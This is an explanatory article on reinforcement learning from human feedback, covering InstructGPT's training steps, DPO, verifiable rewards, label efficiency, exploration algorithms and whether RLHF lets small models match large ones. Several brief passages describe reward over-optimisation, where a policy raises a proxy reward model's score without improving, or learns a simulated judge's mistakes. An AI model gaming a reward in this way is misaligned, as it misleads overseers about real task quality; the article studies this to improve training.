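# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: its effect on the learning efficiency and capability of language models, and what that means for safety

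## What is RLHF, and what would it mean to learn more efficiently?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. People compare outputs, a separate model learns to predict which they will prefer, and a learning algorithm then adjusts the system to produce outputs that this model scores highly. Developers use RLHF mainly on large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

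*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces RLHF to two research groups that in 2011 independently proposed learning from statements of the form "this attempt was better than that one". Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward, and somebody has to write the rule that computes it. Nobody knows how to write that rule for most of what people want from a machine, and a system trained on a poor rule can collect reward without doing the task. Comparing two attempts is much easier, and the person comparing them need not be good at the task. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues used such comparisons to train agents on Atari video games. From 2019 researchers applied the method to language models, many of them working on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

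### The steps, in InstructGPT

The standard example of RLHF is InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Its training had five steps.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model reads an enormous quantity of text and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The resulting base model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts the base version of Llama 3.1 405B with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model correctly completes the sentence with George W. Bush, but then continues with web clutter about the governor of Florida, an executive order and calendar facts about 2009.

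Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the pretrained model to answer prompts. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to 12,725 training prompts, most of which contractors had also written. OpenAI then trained GPT-3 on those answers with the same next-token objective used in pretraining. SFT is limited because it shows the model one acceptable answer at a time and never marks any answer as bad.

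OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine model outputs from best to worst for each of 33,207 prompts. A ranking of four outputs contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the prompts yielded between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons before OpenAI dropped ties. These judgements are noisy. Contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and to limit costs, OpenAI had just one contractor judge each comparison in most cases.

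The reward model learns from the pairs. It is itself a language model, with the last layer replaced so that it puts out one number, a score, in place of a next-token prediction. For a single pair its training loss is

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ is the output the labeller preferred, y⁻ is the one the labeller ranked lower, and r(x, y) is the score the reward model gives to output y for prompt x. The function log is the natural logarithm, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The formula is based on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a judge prefers one item to another depends only on the difference between the two items' strengths.

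Suppose the reward model scores two answers to the same prompt at 1.2 and 0.2. The difference is 1.0, and σ(1.0) is about 0.73, so the scores imply about a 73% chance that a labeller prefers the first answer. If the labeller does prefer the first, the loss is −log 0.73, or about 0.31. If the labeller prefers the second, the loss is about 1.31, and training changes the scores more, and in the opposite direction. Scores of 11.2 and 10.2 would give the same figures, so a score is meaningful only relative to the score of another answer to the same prompt.

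OpenAI averaged this loss over all the pairs in a ranking and trained on those pairs together. The reward model correctly predicted the preferences of the labellers whose rankings it was trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time. Both figures are close to the 73% rate at which labellers agreed with each other.

Reinforcement learning is the last step. The language model in training, now called the policy, receives a prompt and generates an answer; the reward model scores the answer; and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable. The quantity to maximise is the average, over prompts x and over answers y that the policy generates, of

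r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to answer y after prompt x, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the supervised model it started from gives to the same answer. Averaged over answers, the logarithm of their ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. The number β sets the price of moving. Ouyang and colleagues used β = 0.02, at which one extra point of reward pays for a log-ratio of 50. Over an answer of 100 tokens, that allows each token to become on average about 1.65 times as probable as it was at the start.

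The penalty is there because the reward model is only a stand-in for the labellers, and an unreliable one on text unlike the text it learned from. Without the penalty, training can drift into over-optimisation, where the score keeps climbing after the answers have stopped improving. (The final InstructGPT models also trained on some ordinary pretraining text during this step, to limit losses on other tasks.)

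People don't judge any answers during the reinforcement-learning step. OpenAI ran it on 31,144 prompts without labels, from which the policy generated about 256,000 answers. The labelled examples train the reward model, and the policy can then practise on as many unlabelled ones as the developer can afford. Kaufmann and colleagues consider this division of labour one of the method's main advantages, and much of the hope that RLHF uses human effort efficiently is based on it.

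### Direct preference optimisation, AI feedback and verifiable rewards

Three neighbouring methods often go under the name of RLHF, and results from one do not automatically carry over to another.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) keeps the preference labels but drops both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the KL-penalised objective links each reward function to a best policy closely enough that the policy's own probabilities can replace the reward score. Their loss is the reward-model loss above with r(x, y) replaced by β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ). Training raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, most strongly for pairs that the policy currently orders wrongly. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model),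 DPO matched or beat PPO-based RLHF on sentiment control, summarisation and dialogue. It is also much simpler to run, but standard DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs, whereas a reward model can score any number of new answers from the policy as it changes. Lambert, who has built such models, judges that reinforcement learning still tends to do better where performance matters most, though he concedes that the advantage is hard to quantify.

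With AI feedback, a language model compares the outputs in place of a person, following a rubric that people have written. The rest of the pipeline can stay the same. This requires far fewer new human labels, but it usually still relies on earlier human feedback, which was used to train the judging model.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) does not use preferences. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name, keeps the RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a verification function, a program that checks, for example, whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct. This removes the noisy proxy, but only for tasks where such a check exists, which excludes tasks like writing a condolence letter.

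Recipes from 2025 and 2026 mix these methods. DeepSeek R1, an early and influential reasoning model, went through large-scale RLVR and then, as Lambert recounts, a final stage that combined checked rewards with preference reward models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a fully open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, trained with SFT, then DPO, then RLVR, and reports gains for the reasoning version at each stage. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter models used about 200,000 preference pairs for the reasoning version and 260,000 for the version that answers directly. The pairs came from a procedure for constructing contrasting answers, though some of those for the direct-answer version came from a GPT model's judgements. A gain at the preference stage is therefore evidence about learning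 from preferences, but only weak evidence about human labels. The RLVR stage had no KL penalty.

*GLM-5* (2026) describes SFT, then reinforcement learning on reasoning and on agentic tasks (those in which a model acts through software tools), and then a general reinforcement-learning stage for "human-style alignment". Its last step is on-policy distillation, in which a model generates text and a teacher model's probabilities for each token serve as the training signal. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) separates alignment training further, with one expert model trained for agentic work and another for alignment, each by SFT and then reinforcement learning. Distillation then merges the two. InstructGPT-style RLHF is now one of several training methods used together, so its separate effect is harder to measure in current models than it was in 2022.

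### Four claims about efficiency and capability

In machine learning, "sample efficiency" means getting a result from few examples. Applied to RLHF the phrase is ambiguous, because the examples might be human judgements, pretraining text or practice on some later task, and "capability" is no clearer. At least four claims travel under these words:

- RLHF needs fewer preference labels than some alternative to reach the same quality.
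- RLHF lets a smaller or cheaper model reach the quality of a larger one.
- RLHF gives a model abilities that its base model lacked.
- A model that has been through RLHF learns later tasks faster.

Any of these four effects could occur without the others, and their implications for safety differ considerably. Needing fewer labels mainly makes human oversight cheaper, while a new ability or a faster learner is useful to every developer, including those with no interest in safety. Weighing RLHF's benefits against its capability externalities (advances in general AI capability that are a side effect of safety research) requires knowing which of the four effects are real and how large they are.

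Measuring label efficiency requires a learning curve. An experimenter would fix the base model, the prompts and the reinforcement-learning procedure, train reward models on, say, 1,000, 4,000 and 16,000 comparisons, and run the full procedure with each. New judges would then compare the resulting outputs with those of a fixed reference model. Their verdicts give a win rate, the share of comparisons that a model wins, and the more label-efficient method reaches a chosen win rate with fewer labels. The reward model's accuracy is easier to measure, but it is only a proxy for the quality of the policy.

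The number of labels depends on what counts as one. InstructGPT's comparison data can be counted as 33,000 rankings or as several hundred thousand pairs. The pairs within one ranking are far from independent, and when Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them as separate data points, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. A comparison between preference labels and written demonstrations should probably count hours of labellers' time, since writing an answer and ranking several are different tasks. Whether two models reach "the same quality" also depends on the judges' instructions. OpenAI's contractors put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

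Testing the claim about smaller models requires a family of models in several sizes, with and without RLHF. The experimenter looks for the size at which a model without RLHF matches the win rate of a smaller one with it. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, found that labellers preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The difference can be expressed as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how much more pretraining compute would have produced the same improvement. This figure depends heavily on the baseline, which may be a raw base model, one with helpful examples in its prompt, or one that has already had SFT. It should also be net of the compute used for the extra training, which is no longer negligible. Ettinger and colleagues put the training time of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model at about 56 days. Post-training, meaning everything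 after pretraining, took about nine of those days, though in this case it included no classic RLHF.

Win rates cannot show whether a model has gained an ability, because judges may just prefer a clearer layout. Testing for a new ability requires tasks with checkable answers and many attempts at each task. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a base model solves a certain problem in 2% of its attempts, its pass@1 is 2%, but its pass@100 is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%. If RLHF raises pass@1 to 60%, that is a thirtyfold improvement, but the base model could already produce the solution. This would be elicitation, which means making a model reliably use an ability it already had. Evidence for a new ability would be a problem that the trained model solves and the base model fails over a very large number of samples, even with good prompting.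 That evidence would not be conclusive, because the base model might still solve the problem given more samples.

The claim that RLHF helps a model learn later tasks faster is the one people least often test by accident, because testing it requires a second round of training. An experimenter would train two copies of a model, one from before RLHF and one from after, on the same data for a new task, and compare how many examples each needs to reach a set score. The comparison has to separate starting scores from the rate of improvement. If the RLHF model starts at 60% and the other at 40%, and both reach 80% after 1,000 examples, RLHF raised the starting score but did not reduce the number of examples needed to reach 80%.

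Developers report roughly similar comparisons for other kinds of training. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), on a small model from Meta, finds that a stage of on-policy distillation between SFT and reinforcement learning consistently improves the results of the later stage. Ettinger and colleagues similarly claim that Olmo 3's preference tuning prepares the model for effective reinforcement learning. In both cases the training signal in the middle stage came largely from other models, so a test of RLHF would have to repeat the comparison with human labels in that stage.

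## How few human judgements does RLHF need?

Published figures range from about 700 comparisons, for teaching a simulated robot to move, to about 160,000, for one of the first general chat assistants. The number depends on the task and on which outputs people compare and when. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) claim that choosing those outputs well can cut the number of comparisons needed more than tenfold. Their raters were simulated, so the claim is hard to compare with older results from real people.

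### Why a few labels go far

Judging is easier than demonstrating. Almost nobody could control the joints of a one-legged robot to make it do a backflip, but anyone can see which of two attempts came closer. Judging can also be quick. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), contractors took an average of three to five seconds to compare two video clips, each one or two seconds long.

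Each judgement carries little information, however. A single comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit. A ranking of n answers picks out one of n! possible orders, so it supplies at most log₂(n!) bits, or about 18.5 bits for nine answers. Counting the 36 pairs in that ranking as separate one-bit labels overstates the information roughly twofold, because some comparisons follow from others. If A beat B and B beat C, the ranking already places A above C. A labeller who sorts efficiently can rank nine answers with 19 comparisons, which determine the other 17.

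At 18.5 bits each, InstructGPT's 33,207 rankings hold at most 614,000 bits, or about 77 kilobytes. The useful amount was smaller because the judgements were noisy. At the labellers' 73% rate of agreement, one person's verdict on a pair removes only about 0.16 bits of uncertainty about another person's verdict. (The figure is 1 + 0.73 log₂ 0.73 + 0.27 log₂ 0.27, if both verdicts were equally likely beforehand.)

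RLHF can work with so little information because the reward model starts out as a language model, which already distinguishes polite text from rude text and relevant answers from irrelevant ones. The labels could never teach a model English, or what a summary is, but they only have to indicate which of these existing distinctions people care about. If this explanation is right, larger models should learn more from the same few labels, and experiments described below partly support this.

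The policy can then train against the reward model without further human labels. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) ran reinforcement learning on 137,000 prompts from their labelled data and another 369,000 written by a language model. They found that the policy learned about as efficiently from either kind.

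The reward model's scores become less reliable as the policy's answers grow less like those the labellers judged, so labelling a recent answer is usually more useful than labelling an old one. Since 2017, most attempts to reduce the number of labels needed have relied on this in some way.

### From video games to chat assistants

Christiano's team trained agents on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games without giving them the score. The team collected labels while the reward model and the agent were still training, so new labels covered the agent's recent behaviour. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

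With 700 human comparisons per task, the robots performed nearly as well as agents trained on the true reward in all eight tasks. The Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons per game, the agents learned a good deal on most of them but never got past the first level of Qbert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing to judge. On Enduro, a driving game, agents trained on human feedback did better than agents trained on the true score, because the labellers rewarded any progress towards overtaking, and an agent exploring at random rarely overtakes. The researchers also taught the one-legged robot to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of their own time. Each human-feedback result on the benchmark tasks came from a single run, so small differences between them mean little.

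Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours and cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, against about $25 for the computing. At these prices, labels were no longer the main obstacle, and the researchers concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns. That was reasonable for two-second clips, but comparing two long answers to a question about tax law or a piece of code takes far longer, so labels became an obstacle again with language models.

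"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" describes an experiment in which all the human labels were collected at the start of training, and the results were poor. On Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced extremely long rallies. The reward model had captured only part of the goal, and no fresh labels arrived to correct it. Another experiment tested the method of choosing which clips to show people. The usual method was to train three reward models and ask about the clips on which the models disagreed most, but in some tasks this worked worse than picking clips at random.

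They also compared the contractors' labels with simulated ones from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true score. On the robotics tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient, except on one task where they worked better. On most of the Atari games, human labels worked about as well as the same number of simulated ones or slightly worse. They were often about as effective as 40% fewer simulated labels, which would make 5,500 human labels equivalent to about 3,300 simulated ones.

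In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2021) tried to reduce the number of commissioned labels a reward model needs by first training it on public data. This stage, called preference-model pretraining, used millions of pairs of texts from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia. Votes on the first two sites, and editors' reverts of suspected vandalism on Wikipedia, showed which text in each pair people thought better. The model then trained on a small set of comparisons for its actual task.

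Askell and colleagues tested this on seven datasets covering summaries, common-sense inference and ethical judgements. With only 500 pairs from the target task, the extra stage of training on public data clearly raised accuracy for models above about 1 billion parameters, but did not appear to help smaller ones. With 5,000 pairs, large models still gained, but less. The pattern fits the idea that labels select among things a model already represents, although the tests measured the accuracy of the reward model, not the quality of a policy trained with it. The method saves the developer money largely because the public data already contain many judgements that volunteers made for other reasons.

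Pretraining on public judgements worked better when each ranked pair was split into two simpler comparisons. If A ranked above B, the model learned to prefer A tagged "good" to A tagged "bad", and B tagged "bad" to B tagged "good". Accuracy was about 5 percentage points higher than with pretraining on the rankings when the target task supplied 500 pairs, and 2 points higher with 5,000. Askell's team suggest that a model trained on rankings learns one website's scale of quality too rigidly and has to unlearn it for the next task.

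The same study also found that learning from preferences did much better than imitating good examples where quality is a matter of degree, as with summaries. But the two methods did about equally well where an output is simply right or wrong, as with code that passes or fails its tests.

### Asking about the newest answers

Bai's group used preference-model pretraining in their chat assistant and also collected labels in rounds. Their reward models were less reliable at high scores, which they attributed to a shortage of very good answers in the data. To get more of them, they trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its answers, added those comparisons to the old ones, and trained a new reward model and a new policy. They repeated this roughly once a week for about five weeks. RLHF tends to make a policy's answers more alike, so they deployed several versions at once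 to preserve some variety.

The final dataset had 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. Of the helpfulness comparisons, 44,000 involved the starting model, 52,000 involved answers that an early reward model had picked as the best of several, usually 16, and 22,000 came from the weekly policies.

The later policies were trained on more data, so Bai and colleagues ran a controlled comparison. They trained one 52-billion-parameter policy using about 44,000 comparisons of the starting model's answers, and another using the same number split evenly among the three sources. All other settings were identical, and crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. This is good evidence that the choice of answers to label matters when the number of labels is fixed. The experiment didn't measure how many labels a better choice saves, which would require training the first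 policy on larger and larger datasets until it caught up. It also didn't isolate the effect of weekly retraining, because a third of the mixture came from the best-of-several answers.

The data also showed why labels bring diminishing returns. The accuracy of the reward models rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each doubling improved accuracy by about the same amount. The crowdworkers' choices also became harder to predict as the answers got better. The final reward model predicted them correctly 74% of the time on the starting model's answers, 70% on the best-of-several answers and 67% on the weekly policies' answers.

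### When more data stops helping

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained more than 20 models of between 9 and 200 billion parameters and concluded that RLHF benefits less from extra computing power than pretraining does. Asghari and colleagues cite this as a sign that even a large increase in preference data brings insignificant gains. But the experiment in which gains levelled off varied the prompts used to train the policy, which need no human labels, rather than the preference data.

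Hou and colleagues collected more than 200,000 such prompts and tracked the policy as it trained on them. The score from the reward model rose steadily, but results on mathematics and coding tests rose quickly at first and then almost stopped improving. Generating more answers per prompt also had diminishing returns, with most of the benefit coming from going from one answer to four. So although a reward model can score unlimited answers, the policy soon learns little more from the scores. Larger policies also gained less from a fixed reward model. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tests fell from 4.4% for the 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for the 200-billion-parameter one.

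Hou's team did find that more training data helped the reward model. They took 11,000 mathematics questions and varied both the number of questions and the number of solutions to each. They had the reward model choose the best of 4 or 64 answers to new problems. Its choices improved with either kind of data, but for the same number of examples, adding questions helped more than adding solutions per question, and the improvement was nearly linear in the number of questions. The labels in this test recorded whether a solution was correct, so the result may not carry over to human preference labels, which are noisier. On general chat, policies trained with a 9-billion-parameter reward model did better than those trained with a 32-billion-parameter one. The team suspect that the larger model had fitted the noise in the preference data.

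*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports a similar limit on prompts. Raising the share of newly collected training data from 10% to 20% or 50% made the final policy noticeably worse, apparently because good training prompts are scarce. Both results suggest that a developer with a fixed budget should spend it on judgements about varied prompts and not rely on extra training to make up for missing labels. Neither result shows how a policy's quality grows with the number of preference labels, which the Google DeepMind team set out to measure.

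### Efficient Exploration at Scale

Asghari's team started from a 9-billion-parameter model in Google's Gemma family that had been through SFT but not RLHF. They used 200,000 prompts for training, on subjects from creative writing to science, and kept back 1,000 for tuning and 1,000 for the final evaluation. The policy produced two answers to each training prompt, and a simulated rater picked one. The labels arrived in batches of 64. The team measured success by the win rate against the original SFT model.

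They compared four algorithms:

- Offline RLHF collects all its labels on answers from the SFT model, then trains the reward model, then trains the policy.
- Periodic RLHF stops after every 400 batches (25,600 labels), trains a new reward model and policy from the beginning on all the data so far, and uses the new policy to generate the next answers. This is close to Anthropic's weekly procedure.
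- Online RLHF adjusts the existing reward model and policy after each batch of 64.
- Information-directed exploration does the same, but also estimates how unsure the reward model is and uses that to decide which two answers the rater should compare.

Earlier versions of online RLHF had a tendency to improve for a while and then collapse. The new algorithm prevents this with a small change to the learning signal. Suppose the reward model gives a probability p that the rater would prefer answer Y to answer Y′. The policy update then changes the log-probability of Y in proportion to

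p − ½ + ε

The team call the small positive constant ε an affirmative nudge. If p is 0.7 and there is no nudge, Y gets a push of +0.2 and Y′ a push of −0.2. With an ε of, say, 0.05, the pushes become +0.25 and −0.15, so training leans towards reinforcing what the policy generates. The experiments show that this stops the collapse without a lower learning rate, but they don't establish why. One plausible reason is that lowering the probability of a bad answer doesn't determine where that probability goes, and some of it may go to nonsense. Hou's team made a related change, shrinking all negative rewards by a constant factor, which also steadied their training.

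The algorithm estimates uncertainty using 100 small networks attached to the reward model, which together add less than 5% to its parameters. Each network separately predicts the rater's choice. The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, which form 120 possible pairs, and the algorithm sends the rater the pair on which the 100 predictions vary most.

Variation measures how much the networks' predictions differ, not how close they are to 50%. If all 100 networks predict a probability of 0.5, there is no variation, and a label would add little information. If half predict 0.9 and half predict 0.1, the average is still 0.5, but a label shows which half is closer. In one example from the report, the prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The pair of responses with the least variation was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The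 pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral.", which are different answers, so the rater's choice between them is more informative.

Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 labels to reach a win rate that offline RLHF needed more than 200,000 to match. The periodic and online algorithms also did much better than offline RLHF, so the tenfold reduction comes partly from labelling fresh answers, a benefit known since 2017, and partly from choosing informative pairs.

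### How much of the gain would survive real raters?

The simulated rater was a reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger Google model, and trained on real human feedback. It scored the two answers, used the Bradley–Terry formula to convert the difference in scores into a probability of preferring the first, and chose at random according to that probability. The same simulator produced the final win rates.

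This design has some merit. The same simulator supplied the labels for all four algorithms, so none had an obvious advantage, and the random draw made the labels noisy. Asghari's team argue that, because the simulator is far larger than the 9-billion-parameter policy, its choices are complex enough that the results have a good chance of carrying over to people.

But the simulator is also easier to learn from than human raters, because it has one fixed set of preferences that follow exactly the formula the reward model assumes. Real raters disagree with one another, get tired and misread things, and their errors aren't independent draws from a simple probability distribution. As a rough guide, human labels in 2017 experiments ranged from half as useful as simulated ones to about equally useful. If switching to human labels made every algorithm less efficient by the same fraction, the tenfold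 ratio would be unchanged. But an algorithm that selects the pairs with the most uncertain predictions could lose more, because people will judge some of those pairs inconsistently.

Using the simulator as the final judge is the more serious weakness. A policy that quickly learns what the simulator scores highly will also learn its mistakes, and the evaluation counts those mistakes as wins. The experiment therefore measures how quickly each algorithm learns to score well on one particular reward model. This risk appeared in Anthropic's work, where crowdworkers' preferences for the policies did not match the reward models' predictions as training went on. Having people compare the experiment's final answers would have been a fairly cheap check, even with simulated labels in training.

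The label count leaves out several practical difficulties. Using 20,000 labels in batches of 64 means about 312 rounds of updating. One round a week would take six years, so a developer would need raters whose verdicts reach the training run within minutes. Tuning also used the simulator's verdicts on the 1,000 prompts set aside for it, and a developer using real raters would have to pay for those judgements too. Other teams will find the result difficult to check, because the report deliberately omits the detail needed to reproduce it.

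The headline saving also looks larger because it is measured against offline RLHF, the weakest of the four algorithms, which Anthropic had moved beyond by 2022. A developer who already retrains periodically would save less than a factor of ten. According to Asghari's team, earlier papers on choosing labels well reported gains of two to five times, on a much narrower range of prompts. Gains measured against different baselines aren't strictly comparable, but until human raters have tested the new method, it seems safer to expect a saving of a few times over current practice than a tenfold one.

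The report's most striking number, a thousandfold gain, is a projection. The team fitted each algorithm's results with a curve of the form

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b)

where w is the win rate after n labels, a is the number of labels at which the curve passes 50%, and b controls how quickly the remaining losses shrink. Extending the curves, they predict that their algorithm with 1 million labels would match offline RLHF with 1 billion. The billion is 5,000 times the 200,000 labels in the experiment.

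Projections like this are very sensitive to b. Under the formula, the number of offline labels needed to match the efficient algorithm's win rate is proportional to the number of efficient labels raised to the power b₁/b₂, where b₁ belongs to the efficient algorithm and b₂ to the offline one. If 20,000 efficient labels match 200,000 offline labels, and 1 million match 1 billion, then b₁/b₂ is about 2.2. If the true ratio were 1.8, the gain at 1 million labels would be about 230-fold instead of 1,000-fold. The formula also assumes that both win rates keep rising towards 100%. Real raters often disagree, so either curve could level off well before that, and the projected gain would then mean very little.

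### What theory can guarantee

Researchers have also studied this problem mathematically, looking for algorithms guaranteed to find good answers without an impractical number of comparisons. A popular approach, called optimism, treats answers of uncertain quality as though they might be good, which encourages the policy to try them. In practice, this usually means adding a bonus when training the reward model.

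Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, show that optimistic exploration can fail badly when feedback comes as comparisons. Their example has three possible answers, one with a true reward of 1 and two with a reward of 0. An existing algorithm has uncertain estimates of how the two bad answers compare with the good one, so it raises the probability of both. It then draws two answers from its policy for comparison. Since both are almost always bad ones, the result gives no information about how either compares with the good answer, and the uncertainty stays the same.

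They prove that, with probability at least 16%, the algorithm stays well short of the best policy for at least ½ exp(r_max/β) rounds, where r_max is the largest possible reward and β is the weight of the KL penalty. With r_max = 1 and InstructGPT's β of 0.02, that is about 2.6 × 10²¹ rounds. To fix this, they draw one answer from the current policy and the other from the previous one, so that the comparison addresses the uncertainty the bonus was meant to explore.

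For this version, Li and Yan prove that the total shortfall from the best policy over T rounds grows no faster than about T^((β+1)/(β+2)). For small β this is close to the square root of T, so the bound on the average shortfall per round roughly halves each time the number of comparisons quadruples. The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, there are no prompts, and the policy chooses from a fixed list of answers. The bound also grows with the square of the number of answers. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ answers of 100 tokens, so the bound is too large to be useful for a language model. The theorem is more useful for diagnosing which comparisons waste labels.

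Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, find a different fault in the same family of methods. They prove that, with the usual KL penalty, training with a common form of the exploration bonus leads to the same policies as training without it. With some other penalties, the bonus discourages exploration by pushing the policy towards answers that the starting model already gives often. They propose a corrected bonus that favours rarely sampled answers, and report that it outperforms earlier bonuses on alignment tasks.

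The Google DeepMind experiment suggests that estimating uncertainty directly can be practical for large language models, since its 100 small networks add little to the size of the reward model. Li and colleagues regard such estimates as generally too computationally demanding. The experiment's algorithm also avoids using labels on comparisons it can already predict, because it chooses pairs whose outcome is uncertain. But it chooses only among 16 answers from the current policy, so an excellent answer that the policy almost never produces would still be unlikely to reach a rater.

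## Can RLHF make a small model as useful as a large one?

In OpenAI's 2022 tests on everyday writing requests, people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model with RLHF to those of a 175-billion-parameter model without it. RLHF may not make up for such a large difference in size on other tasks, because making the base model larger had done relatively little for its ability to follow instructions. Later experiments also found that part of the gain in human preference from RLHF can come from longer answers.

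### The InstructGPT comparison

Ouyang and colleagues used a test set of 3,196 prompts that customers had typed into the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out its models. The training data contained nothing from these customers. Half of the test prompts had 49 tokens or fewer. In a larger sample from the same source, 46% of prompts asked the model to generate text, such as a story or an advertisement, 12% asked open questions and 11% asked for ideas.

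The judges were OpenAI's contractors, and those who had labelled none of the training data gave similar results to the rest. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time (±3 points). GPT-3 did better with a few-shot prompt, which places worked examples before the customer's request, but the judges still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time (±4 points). They also preferred the small InstructGPT to the large GPT-3 when GPT-3 had the few-shot prompt.

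Two of the researchers had each spent an hour looking for the best few-shot prompt. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a win rate of 85% corresponds to a difference in strength of ln(0.85/0.15), or about 1.73, and 71% corresponds to about 0.90. So the prompt closed roughly half the gap in strength without any training.

The test could have been unfair to GPT-3, because customers had written the prompts for earlier InstructGPT models, which were trained to follow instructions. Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3 itself, and the results were similar.

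OpenAI also tested whether training on other instructions would have worked as well. FLAN and T0 are large collections of public language tasks, such as classification and question answering, rewritten as instructions. OpenAI trained a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on about a million examples from each. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time. Even the SFT model, trained on about 13,000 demonstrations, did better than either, probably because the public tasks resembled only a small part of what customers wanted. Classification and question answering made up about 18% of customers' prompts, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

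### How much came from reinforcement learning?

InstructGPT went through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) before reinforcement learning, so its advantage over GPT-3 comes from both. Labellers preferred the final 175-billion-parameter model to the SFT model of the same size 73.4% of the time, which shows that reinforcement learning improved the model considerably.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared OpenAI's plotted win rates across the three model sizes. Adding a few-shot prompt to GPT-3 helped more than making it 130 times larger. SFT then improved on the prompted model by more than a 30-fold increase in size, and reinforcement learning improved on SFT by more than a 130-fold increase. Because only three sizes were available, a factor of 30 means that a 6-billion-parameter model with the added technique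 beat a 175-billion-parameter model without it, and a factor of 130 means that a 1.3-billion-parameter model did.

These are lower bounds, so they don't prove that reinforcement learning contributed more than SFT. The direct comparisons don't clearly show how much each contributed either. InstructGPT won 73.4% of the time against the SFT model and 71% against GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt, which would make SFT no better than a good prompt, but OpenAI's plots put SFT ahead, and the margins of error overlap. Combining win rates to predict another is also unreliable. If InstructGPT beats the SFT model 73.4% of the time and the SFT model beats the FLAN model about 70% of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula predicts that InstructGPT will beat the FLAN model 87% of the time, but it won 78%.

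OpenAI also used larger models to train the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT. The same 6-billion-parameter reward model scored the answers of every InstructGPT model, and a value function, also with 6 billion parameters, predicted how much reward each answer would earn.

### An earlier result on summaries

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) suggests that a small model can do well without a larger reward model. The researchers trained models to summarise Reddit posts with a dataset of about 65,000 human comparisons, using a policy, reward model and value function of the same size in each run. Labellers then compared the models' summaries with the ones the posters had written. They preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter RLHF model 61% of the time, but those of a supervised model ten times larger only 43% of the time.

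A 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model did better still, so size mattered even after RLHF. Labellers gave 45% of its summaries 7 out of 7, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the Reddit authors. It also summarised news articles almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries, although it had trained only on Reddit posts and its summaries were about half as long.

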